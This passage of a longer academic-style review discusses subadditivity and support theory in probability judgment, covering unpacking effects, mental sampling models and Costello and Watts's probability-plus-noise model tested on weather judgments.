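Financial incentives have mixed effects. They made no real difference to the bets on the die, but Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found significantly fewer errors on the Linda problem with mild incentives than Tversky and Kahneman had reported. Letting people discuss the problem in groups reduced the error rate much further, especially in groups of three rather than two. Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy may matter little for real economic decisions. That seems right when several people compare the options side by side. It seems less applicable to a doctor or analyst who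 works alone and considers only one detailed scenario, because nothing prompts them to compare it with the simpler event.

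## Subadditivity: when the parts are judged likelier than the whole

Additivity is stricter than the conjunction and disjunction rules because it requires the probability of a whole to equal the sum of the probabilities of its non-overlapping parts. In one experiment, participants judged that 58% of deaths in the United States have a natural cause. Other participants gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for all other natural causes. These three estimates should sum to 58%, but they sum to 73%. Psychologists call this subadditivity, meaning that people judge a whole less probable than the sum of its parts. Participants gave no single part a higher number than the whole, so these judgments contain no disjunction fallacy, and the error appears only in the sum.

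### Fault trees

Evidence that splitting an event into parts changes its judged probability goes back at least to research on fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and "all other problems". In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how people respond to different versions of these trees. If a branch is missing, a coherent judge moves its probability to "all other problems". The participants were quite insensitive to what was missing, so readers of an incomplete tree will probably underestimate the risks its author forgot.

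People judged a branch more important when the researchers presented it as two separate branches. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. The number of branches people judged seems to have mattered more than how much detail each one contained.

### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed, as a general explanation, that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a natural cause" and "death from cancer, a heart attack or another natural cause" describe the same event, but people may give them different probabilities because the descriptions bring different things to mind.

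Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. To judge how likely description A is rather than description B, people compare the support for each:

judged P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A. If a doctor finds the evidence for flu worth 6 units and the evidence for a cold worth 4, the judged probability of flu rather than a cold is 6/10, or 0.60. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters. The theory also assumes that unpacking a description, by listing the cases it covers, can raise its support but never lower it. A list may remind people of cases they would have missed, and it draws their attention to cases they already knew about.

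If there are only two descriptions, the formula forces the judgments to sum to one:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1.

A doctor who assigns a probability of 0.60 to flu rather than a cold must assign 0.40 to a cold rather than flu. This property is called binary complementarity. It holds even if the doctor badly misjudges the evidence, as long as both questions compare the same two descriptions.

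With three or more alternatives, the sum can exceed one. Suppose a patient has flu, a cold or an allergy, with support of 6, 3 and 1. When a doctor judges flu "rather than some other illness", that phrase covers the cold and the allergy without naming them. Say that unnamed illnesses get only 80% of the support they would get by name:

| Illness in the question | Its support | Support for the others, named | Support for the others, unnamed | Judgment if named | Judgment if unnamed |
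|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 6 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Cold | 3 | 7 | 5.6 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Allergy | 1 | 9 | 7.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Sum | | | | 1.00 | 1.12 |

The unnamed illnesses get too little weight in every question, so all three judgments come out too high.

The same discount affected the cause-of-death estimates in two ways. Participants who judged cancer compared it with unnamed alternatives, which raised their estimate. Participants who judged natural causes as a whole read a description that named no disease, so natural causes received less support than a list of diseases would have. Both effects widened the gap between 73% and 58%.

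This combination of predictions is unusual. Classical probability theory requires additivity for any number of alternatives. Some rival theories of belief depart from it in the opposite direction. They let belief in an event and belief in its opposite sum to less than one, to leave room for ignorance. *Support Theory* also reports that subadditivity, like the conjunction fallacy, is weaker when people estimate frequencies, and that it is stronger when the evidence fits several of the alternatives. For example, a fever supports both flu and a cold. A doctor asked about either illness may count the fever fully towards that illness but only partly towards the unnamed others, so the estimates for both illnesses rise.

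### Physicians and search planners

Experts' judgments can be subadditive too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old farmer with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. They sum to 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%. Forgetting the alternatives is an unlikely cause, since the four outcomes only divide up the time the patient might have left. The physicians seem to have concentrated on the period named in their question.

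Support theory can reproduce these four averages exactly if the unnamed outcomes get about 41% of the support they would get by name. Giving them full support would turn the estimates into a coherent 6%, 13%, 33% and 48%. This fit only describes the averages and doesn't test the theory, because raising or lowering the support for unnamed outcomes can match any four numbers. The theory rules out only raising it, which would make the sum fall below 100%.

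A simpler explanation is that people overestimate whatever a question asks about. If so, two complementary judgments should also sum to more than 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the farmer's case to 149 medical students, and asked half of them how likely he was to survive his stay in hospital and the other half how likely he was to die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%. This is evidence against simple overestimation, but it doesn't single out support theory. Random error that pulls every judgment towards 50% would also inflate a sum of four judgments while leaving a sum of two near 100%.

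The students' 99% also counts against the possibility that the physicians took the question as a hint that the outcome was likely, and the physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes. Tversky and Koehler had removed the hint more directly by asking people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The percentages for the different digits still summed to more than 100%, although a telephone number clearly gives no information about family size.

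Unpacking also affected diagnosis. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, but the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" got a total of 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

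Each doctor's estimates could be coherent, because the instructions required them to sum to 100%, but the two groups disagreed about the same patient. If the averages also summed to 100%, the probability of ectopic pregnancy fell only from 19% to 15%, whereas under the formula the probabilities of both diagnoses would fall by the same proportion. With so few doctors, this may be chance, but the longer list may also have done more than add weight to the remaining possibilities.

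Descriptions can change treatment too. In another case, 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. All of them read that many diagnoses were possible. Half read a short version whose only example was sinusitis, which doesn't normally warrant a brain scan. The rest read a longer version that also listed several dangerous conditions. Of the students who read the short version, 20% thought a scan was advisable, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

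These medical results mostly compare groups, so they don't show how many individuals were subadditive. A study of 32 men with experience of planning searches also looked at individual judgments. The men estimated how likely it was that a fictional missing person had left the search area. Those who first went through five ways the person could have left thought it more likely that the person had done so. Most of the men also gave the separate scenarios probabilities that summed to more than their estimate that the person had left at all.

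### Listing the parts and judging them separately

The gap between 58% and 73% in the cause-of-death experiment may have arisen because naming the diseases made natural deaths seem likelier, because judging each disease separately inflated the estimates, or both. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking a third group to judge "cancer, a heart attack or another natural cause" in a single question. If that group answered 62%, naming the diseases would account for 4 percentage points of the gap and judging them separately for the other 11.

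Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky built this distinction into the theory in 1997. For an event A made up of the exclusive cases B and C, their version assumes

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C).

The left inequality gives implicit subadditivity, in which a description that lists the cases seems at least as likely as one that doesn't. The right inequality gives explicit subadditivity, in which separate judgments of the cases sum to at least as much as one judgment of the list. In the 1994 theory, the support for a list equaled the sum of the support for its cases.

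Rottenstreich and Tversky suggested two reasons why people might give a list of cases a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give each case separately. They may "repack" the list, reading "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" and thinking simply of homicide. Or they may start from their estimate for one case and raise it too little to account for the others, as Bar-Hillel's participants seemed to do with repeated draws from a bag.

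To test implicit subadditivity, Rottenstreich and Tversky asked people about a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that it would not end in a guilty verdict, and another judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median was higher, perhaps because some people in the first group had not thought of a hung jury. Estimates for homicide also rose when the question mentioned acquaintances and strangers. But *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) points out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted implicit subadditivity three times and found it only twice. The small effects of extra detail in fault trees had been an early sign that implicit subadditivity might be fragile.

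### When examples make an event seem less likely

A more serious problem for support theory is that listing examples of an event can lower its judged probability. In a 1999 experiment, students gave a higher probability to "death from a natural cause" than to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". This effect, called superadditivity, is the reverse of subadditivity and contradicts the theory's assumption about unpacking.

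*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) traced the difference to the choice of examples. Listing typical examples had no effect on people's estimates, while listing atypical ones lowered them. For instance, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". The finding is more telling because Rottenstreich had helped write the revised theory.

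The 2001 experiment by Hadjichristidis and colleagues shows more about how this happens. They gave 162 students in Britain and the United States eight short descriptions, including one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. One group judged how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Other groups judged how likely she was to hate a named pet "or some other types of pets". The named pet was either tarantulas, a typical pet for a child to hate, or horses, an atypical one. Two more groups answered the question without examples, after memorising a list of words for a minute that included either "tarantulas" or "horses".

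| Version | Average judgment |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2 |
| Typical example in the question | 57.3 |
| Atypical example in the question | 44.6 |
| Typical example memorised beforehand | 55.1 |
| Atypical example memorised beforehand | 55.0 |

Having horses in mind made no difference, so the drop of almost 12 points depends on the example being part of the question. This is some evidence against the idea that lists affect judgments by reminding people of cases. The experiment was fairly small, with about 32 students per version and only seven usable descriptions, but the drop was statistically significant across both students and descriptions.

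Students might have read "horses or some other types of pets" as an odd subset of pets, so every version included the phrase "as opposed to loving all pets". This phrase defines the event logically, but it may not fully determine what people picture when they read the question.

#### Averaging or replacing the evidence

Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that support theory could be kept with small changes, such as averaging the support for the examples instead of adding it. Suppose that the pets Sarah would most plausibly hate provide 6 units of support, horses provide 2, and "loving all pets" has 5. With no example, the judgment is 6/11, or 55%. Adding the support for horses would raise it to 8/13, or 62%. Averaging the 6 and the 2 gives 4, which lowers the judgment to 4/9, or 44%, close to the students' actual judgments.

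Averaging would also explain why, in another experiment, people who read about Linda found more support for "journalist" than for "journalist or realtor". This disjunction fallacy resembles the averaging that Carlson and Yates proposed. The effect disappeared when people judged the probability that a randomly selected American had these jobs, so people may average when they judge by similarity and add when they judge by frequency.

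Another repair is to assume that the listed examples replace the ones people would have thought of anyway. Sloman and his co-authors favoured this idea and called it narrow interpretation. People who read "a disease" think of typical fatal diseases, while people who read a list think mainly of the diseases on it. A list of typical diseases should therefore leave the estimate unchanged, a list of atypical, rarely fatal ones should lower it, and a list of atypical but strongly supported examples should raise it. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, summarises this work and reports that the experiments confirmed all three predictions. The hung jury could be an example of the last kind, an outcome that few people think of when they picture an acquittal but that seems quite plausible once they read it. If so, narrow interpretation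 explains one of the main results in favour of support theory as well as the results against it.

People also judge an event likelier when the examples given are varied than when they are similar. In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked questions such as how likely a random Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" in the next month. Replacing Budapest and Prague with Marseilles and Helsinki raised the judgments overall, although the researchers had matched the cities for how typical they were and how much support they offered. Three cities in eastern Europe may keep people thinking about that region, while scattered cities may bring more of the continent to mind. In a pilot with 86 people, the average judgment without examples fell between the averages for similar and varied examples.

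Even ordinary examples can lower a judgment. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which listing details often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could easily think of those details themselves. A longer description is harder to take in, and people appear to treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. A list can also raise the judgment by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. This can explain the mixed results, but it also makes it hard to predict whether a list will raise or lower the judgment on a new question.

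### Mental sampling

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, derive both the rise and the fall from one process. Suppose a friend is looking at a photograph that contains a table, and asks you how likely it is that the photograph also contains an object whose name begins with C. They propose that people imagine possible scenes one after another and answer with the share of those scenes that contain such an object.

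The process starts from an example in the question or, if there is none, from a scene that comes to mind because such scenes are common. At each step, the person thinks of another scene and moves to it if it is likelier than the current one. If it is less likely, the chance of moving is its probability divided by the current scene's, so a scene that is a quarter as likely replaces the current one a quarter of the time. A person who doesn't move counts the current scene again. This is a standard statistical technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. With enough steps, it gives the correct probability from any starting point, but people take too few steps, so their estimates still depend on where they started.

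If the question mentions a chair, the person starts from a likely scene, rejects most alternatives, and keeps counting scenes with a chair in them, which raises the estimate. If the question mentions a cow, almost any alternative is more likely, so the person soon switches to other scenes. These often contain nothing beginning with C, so the estimate falls.

In the first experiment, 59 people had 20 seconds to answer each question. Their estimates were higher when the question gave the examples "a chair, a computer, a curtain" than when it gave none, and lower when it gave "a cannon, a cow, a canoe". Both effects also appeared with 62 people who had only five seconds, and with 69 people who were remembering digits at the same time.

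Atypical examples lower estimates more reliably than typical examples raise them. A further experiment, with 180 people, kept the examples the same and changed the object in the scene. A crosswalk, for instance, is typical beside a road but atypical beside a sink. Atypical examples again lowered the estimates, but typical ones did not raise them. In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) then found both effects among 84 people. They also asked each person a second question without examples, such as the chance of an object beginning with C or R. Estimates were still lower if the earlier question had mentioned atypical objects, while typical objects had no reliable effect.

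The model also predicts that both effects will grow when people are rushed or distracted, because they take fewer steps. The results only partly support this. In the five-second experiment, faster answers showed a larger rise after typical examples but no clearly larger fall after atypical ones. Having to remember digits enlarged the fall but not the rise.

It is still unclear why typical examples raised estimates in these experiments but not in the work of Sloman and colleagues, where the only sign of a rise came from a question about guns sold in hardware stores. That question gave a staple gun as its example, which widened the category. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that their 20-second limit revealed an effect that fades when people have longer to think. This can't be the whole explanation, because the experiment with the road and the sink had the same limit and found no rise.

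The sampling model has one advantage over rivals based on imperfect memory or random error, including Costello and Watts's noise model. It can make an event seem either more or less likely when its parts are listed, while Dasgupta and colleagues point out that those rivals can only make it seem more likely.

### Two alternatives that sum to less than one

Binary complementarity also has exceptions. In 1999 Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz found that judgments of two complementary alternatives can sum to less than one when people know little in favour of either. For example, suppose two liquids have different freezing points that hardly anyone knows. One group judges how likely the first is to freeze at the higher temperature, and another group judges the same for the second. If neither group finds much reason to say yes, both might answer 0.40, for a sum of 0.80.

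Support theory cannot produce answers of 0.40 to both questions, because in the theory the judged probability depends only on the relative support for the two alternatives. Equal support gives 0.50 whether each side has 1 unit or 10. People who answer 0.40 to both questions must be judging the named alternative partly on its own merits instead of comparing it fully with the other.

Familiarity can also make probability judgments incoherent. On average, people judge familiar events likelier than unfamiliar ones, but they also judge the opposites of familiar events likelier than the opposites of unfamiliar ones. These judgments are inconsistent because the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one, so if an event is likelier, its opposite must be less likely. This probably happens because people attend mostly to the evidence for whatever they are judging, and they know more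 evidence both for and against familiar events.

The sampling model doesn't solve this problem. Dasgupta and her co-authors get complementarity by assuming that people use the same imagined cases for an event and its opposite, and sort each case into one or the other. The two shares of cases then sum to one. Their sum could differ from one only if the two questions made people start from different cases.

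### What remains of support theory

The claim that people judge descriptions of events, rather than the events themselves, still holds. If people were judging the event itself, mentioning a cow in the question could not lower anyone's estimate. The formula is less secure. It predicted the medical students' 99% well, but it fails for obscure alternatives. Complementarity therefore looks less like a law of judgment than a good approximation for cases where people can think of evidence for both sides.

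The evidence favours the 1997 version's inequality about separate judgments over its inequality about lists. The physicians' four outcomes, the search planners' scenarios and the split branches of the fault tree all fit the idea that people give parts more probability when they judge them one by one. The inequality about lists fails as a general rule, because a list can raise a judgment, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the examples in it.

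The difference matters for Redelmeier and colleagues' advice to doctors, which is to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. A form with a separate box for each disease would probably bring neglected diagnoses to a doctor's attention, though the probabilities might need rescaling to sum to 100%. A form that mentions a few rare diseases within one question about "any other disease" could instead lead the doctor to underestimate the whole category.

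## Why errors depend on the balance of positive and negative terms

Support theory attributes subadditivity to the alternatives that a question leaves unnamed, while Costello and Watts attribute it to random errors of memory. Their model, probability theory plus noise, also covers sums in which some judgments are subtracted. It predicts the error in each sum from the number of judgments added and the number subtracted.

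### How random errors pull judgments towards one half

Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain by recalling many days and counting the rainy ones. Costello and Watts assume that people sometimes count a rainy day as dry or a dry day as rainy, and that both mistakes happen at the same rate, d, which is below one half. If someone recalls 100 days, 30 of them rainy, and d is 0.1, they will on average count 27 of the 30 rainy days and 7 of the 70 dry ones as rainy, giving an estimate of 0.34 instead of 0.30.

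If P is the share of records that really contain the event, then

average judgment = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

The random errors don't cancel, because there are more dry days to misread as rainy than rainy days to misread as dry, so the estimated probability of rain comes out too high. For an event that happens on most days, the estimate comes out too low. The two kinds of mistake balance only when the true probability is one half. Every estimate therefore moves a fraction 2d of the way towards one half, where d is the chance of misreading any one day. This shrinkage fits an old finding that people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

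The model treats "rain and cold" like "rain". Each remembered day either was rainy and cold or was not, and people misread this at the same rate d. They don't multiply or average the separate probabilities of rain and cold. The shares in memory may be inaccurate, but they are coherent because they all describe the same set of days. Costello and Watts propose that an automatic process counts cases, and that these counts follow the rules of probability even if the person doesn't consciously know them.

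### From one judgment to a sum of judgments

A probabilistic identity gives each judgment a weight. In the addition law, the weights are +1 for rain, +1 for cold, −1 for "rain and cold" and −1 for "rain or cold". Let W be the sum of the weights, which is the term balance, and let k be the value that the identity must have. Coherent probabilities satisfy

w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … = k.

Now put the average judgment, (1 − 2d)P + d, in place of each P. The parts that contain P still add up to k, multiplied by (1 − 2d). The leftover d appears once for every unit of weight, which makes dW in total. So the sum of the judgments averages (1 − 2d)k + dW, and its distance from the required value is

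average deviation = d(W − 2k).

The probabilities of the particular events cancel, so the error should be the same whether the events are rare or common, related or unrelated.

| What the identity combines | Balance W | Required value k | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The addition law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An event and its opposite | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Any identity with one surplus positive term | 1 | 0 | d |
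| Any identity with two surplus positive terms | 2 | 0 | 2d |
| n exclusive parts, minus their whole | n − 1 | 0 | (n − 1)d |
| n exclusive alternatives that cover every possibility | n | 1 | (n − 2)d |

Subadditivity and binary complementarity both come out of the same formula, without any assumption about how people read descriptions.

The formula fits some earlier results better than others. In the cause-of-death experiment, three parts exceeded their whole by 15 percentage points, which is 2d, so d is only 0.075. The Tel Aviv physicians' judgments are harder to explain. Their four outcomes covered every possibility and summed to 164%, which requires a d of 0.32. But in the model, an average judgment can't fall below d, because even someone with no memory of an event would misread that share of the records as containing it. The physicians gave death in hospital an average of only 14%,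 so d is at most 0.14 and the four judgments should sum to at most 128%. The confidence interval for their sum started at 134%. Noise of this kind probably explains part of the physicians' excess but not all of it. It also can't explain why judgments of two obscure alternatives sum to less than one, since the model always predicts a sum of exactly one.

### The eight identities

With d at 0.1, the average judgments in the earlier weather example are as follows:

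| Event | Coherent probability | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Cold | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Rain and cold | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Rain or cold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rain and not cold | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Cold and not rain | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The least likely event gains most, and "rain or cold" stays where it was.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, list eight identities that use only these six kinds of judgment. All eight come from Costello and Watts, and all must equal zero. With A for rain and B for cold, the judgments above give these results:

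| Name | Identity | Balance | Result when d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.50 = 0 |
| Z2 | P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.42 − 0.18 = 0 |
| Z3 | P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Z4 | P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.42 + 0.18 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Z5 | P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | 1 | 0.18 + 0.26 − 0.34 = 0.10 |
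| Z6 | P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | 1 | 0.26 + 0.26 − 0.42 = 0.10 |
| Z7 | P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 0.18 + 0.26 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Z8 | P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + 2P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2 | 0.18 + 0.26 + 0.52 − 0.34 − 0.42 = 0.20 |

In Z8 the judgment of "rain and cold" counts twice, so four units of positive weight stand against two negative ones.

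Four of the eight identities can be derived from the other four, so they are not eight separate tests. Adding Z3 to Z5 gives Z7, and adding Z5 to Z6 gives Z8. Subtracting Z4 from Z3 gives Z2, and subtracting Z5 from Z4 gives Z1. If the four identities with one surplus term (Z3 to Z6) all have the same average, the balanced ones (Z1 and Z2) must average zero, and the last two (Z7 and Z8) must average twice that shared value. The noise model's additional prediction is that the four averages will be equal and positive.

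### Tests with Irish weather

Costello and Watts first tested the addition law on answers that Costello had collected for a study of conjunction and disjunction fallacies. In that study, 83 students in Dublin judged the weather on a randomly selected day in Ireland. The events were cloudy, windy, sunny and thundery, each paired with cold, frosty and sleety to make 12 pairs. About half of the students gave probabilities, and the rest estimated how many days out of 100 would have that weather. The questions came in random order.

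Each student's four judgments for a pair give one value of Z1, for a total of 996 values. Their mean was 0.007, almost exactly the predicted zero. The standard deviation was 0.27, so individual values were often far from zero, but about equally often above and below it. The students committed a conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases and a disjunction fallacy in 51%, and those who committed many fallacies had similar average Z1 values to those who committed few.

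About 55% of the answers were multiples of five, so Costello and Watts checked whether rounding could have produced or hidden the effect. They simulated the model with and without rounding and got essentially the same distribution of sums.

A single balanced identity cannot show how surplus terms affect the error, so the second experiment added questions such as "cold and not windy". The events were cold, rainy and icy, each paired with windy, cloudy and sunny. Of the 68 students who took part, Costello and Watts excluded two, one who had answered 100 to nearly every question and one who had answered 0. They later repeated the test with 60 other students and ten pairs of weather events, in two sets of five (*A model of conditional probability judgment*, 2016). They reported the first six identities, and the last two follow by addition.

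| Identity | Prediction | 2014, nine pairs | 2016, first five pairs | 2016, other five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 | 0 | −0.039 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Z2 | 0 | 0.038 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Z3 | d | 0.254 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Z4 | d | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Z5 | d | 0.265 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Z6 | d | 0.262 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Z7 | 2d | 0.487 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Z8 | 2d | 0.527 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Sums with one surplus term were about 0.25, and those with two were about 0.5. The balanced sums were close to zero, although Z2 reached −0.08 in one set.

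The 2014 column probably contains an error. Z3 and Z5 must add up to Z7, but 0.254 and 0.265 make 0.519, not 0.487. The values for each pair, which Costello, Watts and Fisher give in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, show where the error is. They report a Z3 of 0.56 for "windy" and "cold", but the other identities for that pair imply about 0.29. Correcting this lowers the overall mean of Z3 to about 0.22, and the links with Z5 and Z6 imply a mean close to zero for Z2. Costello and Watts had stressed that Z1 and Z2 together averaged −0.0001, but that average should probably be about −0.02, which is less striking though still small compared with a quarter.

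#### Differences between people

If d measures how noisy a person's memory is, someone with a high estimate of d from one identity should also have high estimates from the others. Costello and Watts estimated d for each student in the second experiment from each of the six unbalanced identities (halving the last two). The estimates agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.79. Students with a higher d also committed more conjunction fallacies (a correlation of 0.57) and more disjunction fallacies (0.43). The model predicts this because noisier judgments are more often in the wrong order.

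These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The identities share terms, and two of them are sums of others, so some agreement between them is inevitable. The link with fallacies is also partly automatic, because the students' fallacies helped to raise the estimates of d that are supposed to explain them. If a student judges "cold and windy" more probable than "cold", the two positive terms of Z5 must add up to more than the negative one, whatever the student says about "cold and not windy". A disjunction fallacy likewise makes Z3 or Z4 positive.

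#### Differences between events

In the pair-by-pair results of the second experiment, the choice of events affected the values, although under the formula it should not matter. Leaving aside the doubtful 0.56, the values for identities with one surplus term ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. For "cloudy" and "rainy" alone, they were 0.13, 0.35, 0.43 and 0.20. With 66 students, chance could hardly produce differences that large.

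A later version of the model allows for some variation. Costello and colleagues assume that people misread combinations, such as "rain and cold", more often than single events, at a rate of d + Δd. The balanced identities then no longer cancel completely. The average of Z1 becomes

2Δd × (P(A) + P(B) − 1),

which is negative for two unlikely events and positive for two likely ones. In the weather example, a Δd of 0.05 would raise the judgment of "rain and cold" from 0.26 to 0.29 and leave "rain or cold" at 0.50, so the addition law would miss by −0.03. The identities with one surplus term would spread out between 0.13 and 0.17 instead of all being 0.10, and Z7 would rise to 0.30.

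This fits some of the pairs. Subtracting Z5 from Z4 gives a Z1 of −0.11 for "sunny" and "icy", which are both fairly unlikely in Ireland, and +0.06 for "cold" and "cloudy", which are both likely. It fits "cloudy" and "rainy" badly. Z2 is −0.22 for that pair, and the extended model makes Z2 equal to 2Δd times the difference between the two probabilities. That difference can't be larger than 1, so even a Δd of 0.1 couldn't take Z2 below −0.2. Perhaps students find it odd to think about a rainy day that isn't cloudy, and answer a somewhat different question. The formula describes averages over many pairs much better than individual pairs.

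#### Is a quarter too much?

A mean of 0.25 implies that the students misread one record in four, and that every judgment moved halfway to 50%. Costello and colleagues consider this rate unreasonably high, because simulations of conjunction fallacies had fitted best with a rate of about 0.1. The values of the identities were skewed, with a median of 0.2 and a most common value of 0.1. Costello and colleagues suggest that these two figures reflect the noise better than the mean.

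That seems only a partial answer, because the formula is about means. If the typical rate is 0.1 and the mean is 0.25, either some students misread far more than one record in four or something other than misreading adds to the error. The judgments in the first experiment also suggest a lower rate. They averaged 0.17 for "thundery" and 0.18 for "sunny and sleety", both too low for an average misreading rate of 0.25. The comparison is loose because those were different students, but they came from the same department and answered the same sort of question.

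### Other events and another laboratory

Zhu and colleagues tested the identities at the University of Warwick. In their first experiment, 59 people estimated the chances of different kinds of weather on a random day in England, as percentages. They answered every question once in each of three shuffled rounds, and the researchers averaged each person's answers before calculating the identities. The two pairs of events were unusual because "icy" and "frosty" are both rare and tend to occur together, while "normal" and "typical" are both common and mean nearly the same. According to the summary in Zhu and Griffiths (2024), *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, the means of Z1 and Z2 were close to zero, those of Z3 to Z6 were above zero, and those of Z7 and Z8 were about twice as large as those of Z3 to Z6.

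People may misread questions that use near-synonyms. Someone who hears "normal or typical" may take the second word as another name for the first, as in "bell-shaped or Gaussian". Zhu and colleagues had also run an experiment with 84 people in which the pairs included "cold" and "rainy", and "windy" and "cloudy". These events are only loosely related, and the identities showed the same general pattern, so the effect doesn't depend on the odd wording of the first experiment or on the participants being Irish students.

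It also appears with future events, which people can't remember. In September 2014, Costello and colleagues asked 19 students about five pairs of such events, in which the first made the second more likely. One pair was a rise in Irish cigarette taxes and a fall in smoking the following year. Another was Germany reaching the final of the next European football championship and then of the next World Cup. Applying the model to these questions requires assuming that people count imagined outcomes in the same noisy way as remembered ones.

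| Identity | Balance W | Required value k | Prediction | Average over the five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 1 | 0 | d | 0.41 |
| Z4 | 1 | 0 | d | 0.36 |
| Z5 | 1 | 0 | d | 0.31 |
| Z6 | 1 | 0 | d | 0.36 |
| Z7 | 2 | 0 | 2d | 0.72 |
| Both, only the first, only the second, or neither | 4 | 1 | 2d | 0.75 |

The last row tests a part of the formula that the eight identities leave out. Four judgments that cover every possibility have a balance of four, but they must sum to one instead of zero, so the formula predicts an excess of 2d rather than 4d. The students' sums exceeded one by 0.75 on average, close to the 0.72 for Z7 and about half of what counting surplus terms alone would predict.

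The errors were larger than in the judgments about the weather. A d of about 0.36 would move each judgment more than 70% of the way to one half. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 19 students and five pairs, but it makes sense that people would give vaguer answers about next year's smoking rates than about rain.

### Answering 50% to everything

Consider what happens as d approaches one half. The average judgment, (1 − 2d)P + d, becomes 0.5 whatever P is. Someone who misread half of all records would be guessing, and would give the same averages as someone who ignored the questions and typed 50 every time. This is what the second person's answers produce:

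| Identity | Answering 50% to everything | Dublin students, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (Z1, Z2) | 0 | −0.04 and 0.04 |
| One surplus term (Z3 to Z6) | 0.5 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| Two surplus terms (Z7, Z8) | 1 | 0.49 and 0.53 |

Constant answers of 50% follow the addition law, and they satisfy complementarity because 50% and 50% make 100%. The errors are 0, 0.5 and 1, again in the ratio of zero to one to two. Zhu and Griffiths point out the resemblance, and treat 0.5 and 1 as the limits that the identities approach when a judge has no information about the events. These limits apply only to answers that shrink towards one half. The student whom Costello and Watts excluded for answering 100 to nearly everything would have scored close to 1 and 2.

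The size of the errors alone also cannot distinguish the students from someone who gives the same answer every time. Typing 25 for every question would produce errors of 0, 0.25 and 0.50, almost exactly the students' means. More generally, suppose that people's judgments follow any straight line, aP + b, where the underlying probabilities P are coherent. In an identity that must equal zero, the terms in P cancel, leaving b times the balance. All eight identities therefore measure b, the amount that every judgment has in common, but give no information about a, how strongly the judgments respond to the events.

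Complementarity fills part of this gap. People's judgments of an event and its opposite usually sum to about 100%, whereas two answers of 25% sum to 50%. A straight line gives a sum of 100% only if 2b + a = 1, which is the same as shrinkage towards one half. But a can still be zero, as it is for the person who always answers 50%.

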